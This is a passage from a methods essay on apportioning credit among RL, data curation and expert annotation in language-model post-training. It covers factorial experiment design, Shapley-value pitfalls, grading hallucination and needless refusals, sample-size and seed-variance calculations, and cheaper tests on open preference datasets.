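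Reporting that RL contributes 44% of the improvement would mislead almost anyone who used the figure. A developer who adds RL gains 2 points with random data and 12 with curated data, but never 7, the Shapley value behind that percentage. If the rate were instead 31% with curation alone and 33% with RL alone, the Shapley values would still be 9 for curation and 7 for RL, but there would be no interaction, and both developers would gain exactly 7 points from RL. Researchers should publish all four rates because the percentages are the same in both cases.

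Expert annotation makes the credit even harder to divide, because preference training can't run without labels from some source. The experiment can therefore measure only the effect of using experts instead of a named alternative, such as crowdworkers. With that change as the third factor, there are six orders of adding the factors to average over and eight combinations whose rates need to be published.

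Interactions this strong do occur. *AutoMaster* guides the model that writes the demonstrations and selects among the results. On tests of computer agents, plain SFT scored 22.47%, each step alone scored lower, and the two together scored 28.09%. The interaction was therefore more than 5.6 points, and anyone who tested the steps only separately would have dropped both.

Another way to assign credit is to estimate what would be lost without an ingredient. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) define a training stage's effect as the change in the final model's behaviour if that stage's updates had not happened. They estimate it without retraining, by adding up the approximate effects of the individual updates. In the invented example, this definition would give RL 12 points and curation 14. Each number is correct as the effect of leaving out that ingredient, but they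 can't be shares of the whole improvement because they add up to 26 points and the whole improvement is 16.

### Outcomes, prompts and graders

To measure hallucination, the researchers need to record right answers, wrong answers, confident errors and abstentions. For safety behaviour, they need to record harmful answers and needless refusals. They also need to test both kinds of steerability, using types of constraints that were absent from training. They should report each outcome separately, because the 18 copies may rank differently on each.

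To control for abstention, the researchers can rank each copy's answers by confidence and compare error rates on, for example, the most confident 60%. A copy will do better on this test if it has become better at judging its own answers, but not if it merely abstains more often.

The experiment should also control for answer length. Dubois and colleagues found that choosing the best of 16 answers with a reward model raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters, and that both the crowdworkers and the AI annotators preferred longer answers. Graders should therefore record both the number of false claims per answer and the share of claims that are false. The researchers can repeat the test with a length limit in the prompt, though they will need to treat any copy that ignores the limit separately.

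Half of the prompts should require expertise, such as questions about drug interactions, and half should not, such as requests for a two-paragraph summary. If experts' labels help because of what experts know, the benefit should be larger on the prompts that require expertise. An equal benefit on both halves would suggest that the experts were just more careful. The training pool should have the same mixture, and each expert should label only prompts in their own field.

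The graders must not be the people or models who supplied the training labels, and they shouldn't know which copy wrote an answer. The choice of grader can change which model comes out ahead. Dubois and colleagues trained one SFT model on 10,000 demonstrations and another on 52,000. Human judges gave the model trained on fewer demonstrations the higher win rate (44.3% compared with 40.7%), but AI judges gave it the lower one (36.7% compared with 39.2%). If the AI annotators in the training experiment also graded the answers, the copies trained on AI labels could win by matching the graders' preferences. Other specialists have to grade the answers to the specialist prompts. *Multimodal RewardBench* reports that its experts' annotations improved when they were told to focus on major errors and omissions.

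### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose one copy hallucinates on 24% of prompts and another on 28%. The usual formula for the number of prompts each copy has to answer is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. With $p_1=0.24$ and $p_2=0.28$, this gives 7.85 × 0.384 / 0.0016, or about 1,900 independent prompts per arm of the comparison.

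*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compared a model trained by SFT on curated data with one that also went through DPO, using only 150 prompts and 450 human judgements. The DPO version did somewhat better, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. With 150 independent prompts per arm, the hallucination rate would have to fall from about 39% to 24% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

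If both copies answer the same prompts, the experiment needs fewer, because some questions are hard for every model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models question by question. When their scores have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference, so about 950 shared prompts would do. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

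Related prompts make the results less precise. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 groups of related ones, and Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. A hundred questions about the same drug leaflet likewise provide much less information than a hundred about different drugs. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons.

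Interactions are harder to detect than average effects because they involve four rates, each with its own error. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a statistics blog post, explains that in a balanced experiment, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect (an ingredient's average effect). If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, detecting it with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as much data. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect would have only 10% power for such an interaction, and the estimates that reached significance would be more than three times too large on average.

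The interaction in the invented example is larger than either main effect, and about 700 independent prompts for each of the four combinations would be enough to detect it. A smaller interaction of 4 points would need about 4,400. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows a similar pattern for medical trials, where the total sample required rises from 664 to 2,656 and then 10,624 as the interaction shrinks.

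All of these figures leave out variation between training runs. Two runs on identical data can produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the order of the data and the sampled answers. Suppose the hallucination rate has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs (another invented figure). The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 2.8 points from training alone, so no number of prompts could reliably reveal a 4-point effect. Eight runs per arm with about 3,800 independent prompts would restore power to roughly 80%.

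A factorial experiment needs fewer runs than testing each factor separately, because every run counts towards several comparisons. Two seeds for each of the 18 combinations make 36 runs, of which 12 use DPO and 12 use RL. That is enough to compare the methods on average, but not to measure every interaction. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with a second base model, because the same preference data can affect two models very differently, as Djuhera and colleagues found with Llama and Qwen.

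Most of Dubois and colleagues' methods took less than two hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, using 7B models and 10,000 comparisons. At that speed, 72 runs would take about six days. Expert labels are likely to cost more than the computing. At ten minutes per pair, two sets of 10,000 would cost over $800,000.

### Cheaper tests with existing data

Researchers could start with MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of responses, and train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers'. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on this dataset with 30 seeds per method, so repeated runs are feasible. The comparison should use only pairs on which each group has a clear preference. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which also uses MultiPref, discards tied votes, but doing this separately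 for experts and crowdworkers would leave the two groups with different pairs.

The next step is to swap the two reward models, keep everything else the same, and measure the effect on the chat model. In the version that needs the least compute, each reward model picks from the same 16 answers, as in Ivison and colleagues' experiment. Dubois and colleagues' results suggest this is a reasonable preview of PPO. Picking the best of 16 answers with a reward model trained on human labels won 51% of comparisons, compared with 44% for the starting model and 55% for PPO. If the expert and crowdworker reward models pick equally accurate answers, a full PPO run is less likely to show a difference.

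DPO is another option. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* trained chat models on MultiPref with DPO and two related methods, using just three workstation graphics cards. *RE-PO* (2025) compared ordinary DPO on MultiPref with a version that estimates how reliable each annotator is. The second version scored 2.4 to 5.1 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 across two models. So how training treats different annotators can affect the finished chat model, at least on a measure of general quality. Neither experiment separates the experts from the crowdworkers, but the same setup could be used to do so.

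To test curation, researchers can remove one data source and retrain the model. They should replace the removed pairs with an equal number from the remaining sources, or the model will also get less training. Djuhera and colleagues have published labels for the topic, difficulty and prompt quality of every pair in five open datasets, which makes such removals easy to define. The result measures what a source adds when all the others are present, which corresponds to RL's 12 points in the invented example, not its 2.

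The open Tülu 3 checkpoints and data allow a fuller experiment on two of the factors. Starting from the SFT checkpoint, anyone with enough computing power could train models with each method on random and curated selections of the same comparisons.

Human labels are the main obstacle to adding the third factor. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He puts a fairly small contract for new comparisons at about $500,000, and the standard terms often forbid publishing the data. Researchers would have to negotiate the right to publish before collecting any labels, because others could not check the experiment without the labels.

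### What existing studies have combined

No study seems to have crossed all three factors, although one may have gone unnoticed. Several have covered part of the design.

| Study | Training method | Data selection | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | DPO and PPO | Five datasets | Change with the dataset |
| Dubois and colleagues | Several, including PPO | Fixed | Crowdworkers and AI |
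| *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* | SFT, DPO and an iterated form of DPO | One source, filtered differently for each method | Three AI models, swapped only for the iterated method |
| Djuhera and colleagues | DPO | Five datasets and a curated mixture | Change with the dataset |

Ivison and colleagues used datasets that differ in prompts, answers and annotators at once, so any of these could explain why PPO's advantage over DPO varied between the datasets.

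Dubois and colleagues came closest to combining different training methods with different annotators. When people judged the results, the starting model won 44% of comparisons. PPO's effect depended on the labels, raising the win rate to 55% with crowdworkers' labels and 50% with GPT-4's, but lowering it to 43% with AI labels that the team had deliberately made inconsistent to imitate human variation.

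For the other methods, people judged the models trained on human labels and AI judged the models trained on AI labels, so the published results can't show whether PPO depends on its annotators more than SFT does. The ranking of the methods was similar in both cases, which suggests that a ranking found with AI labels may also hold with human labels. The experiment used no expert annotators and measured general preference, so it doesn't show how expertise affects hallucination or safety.
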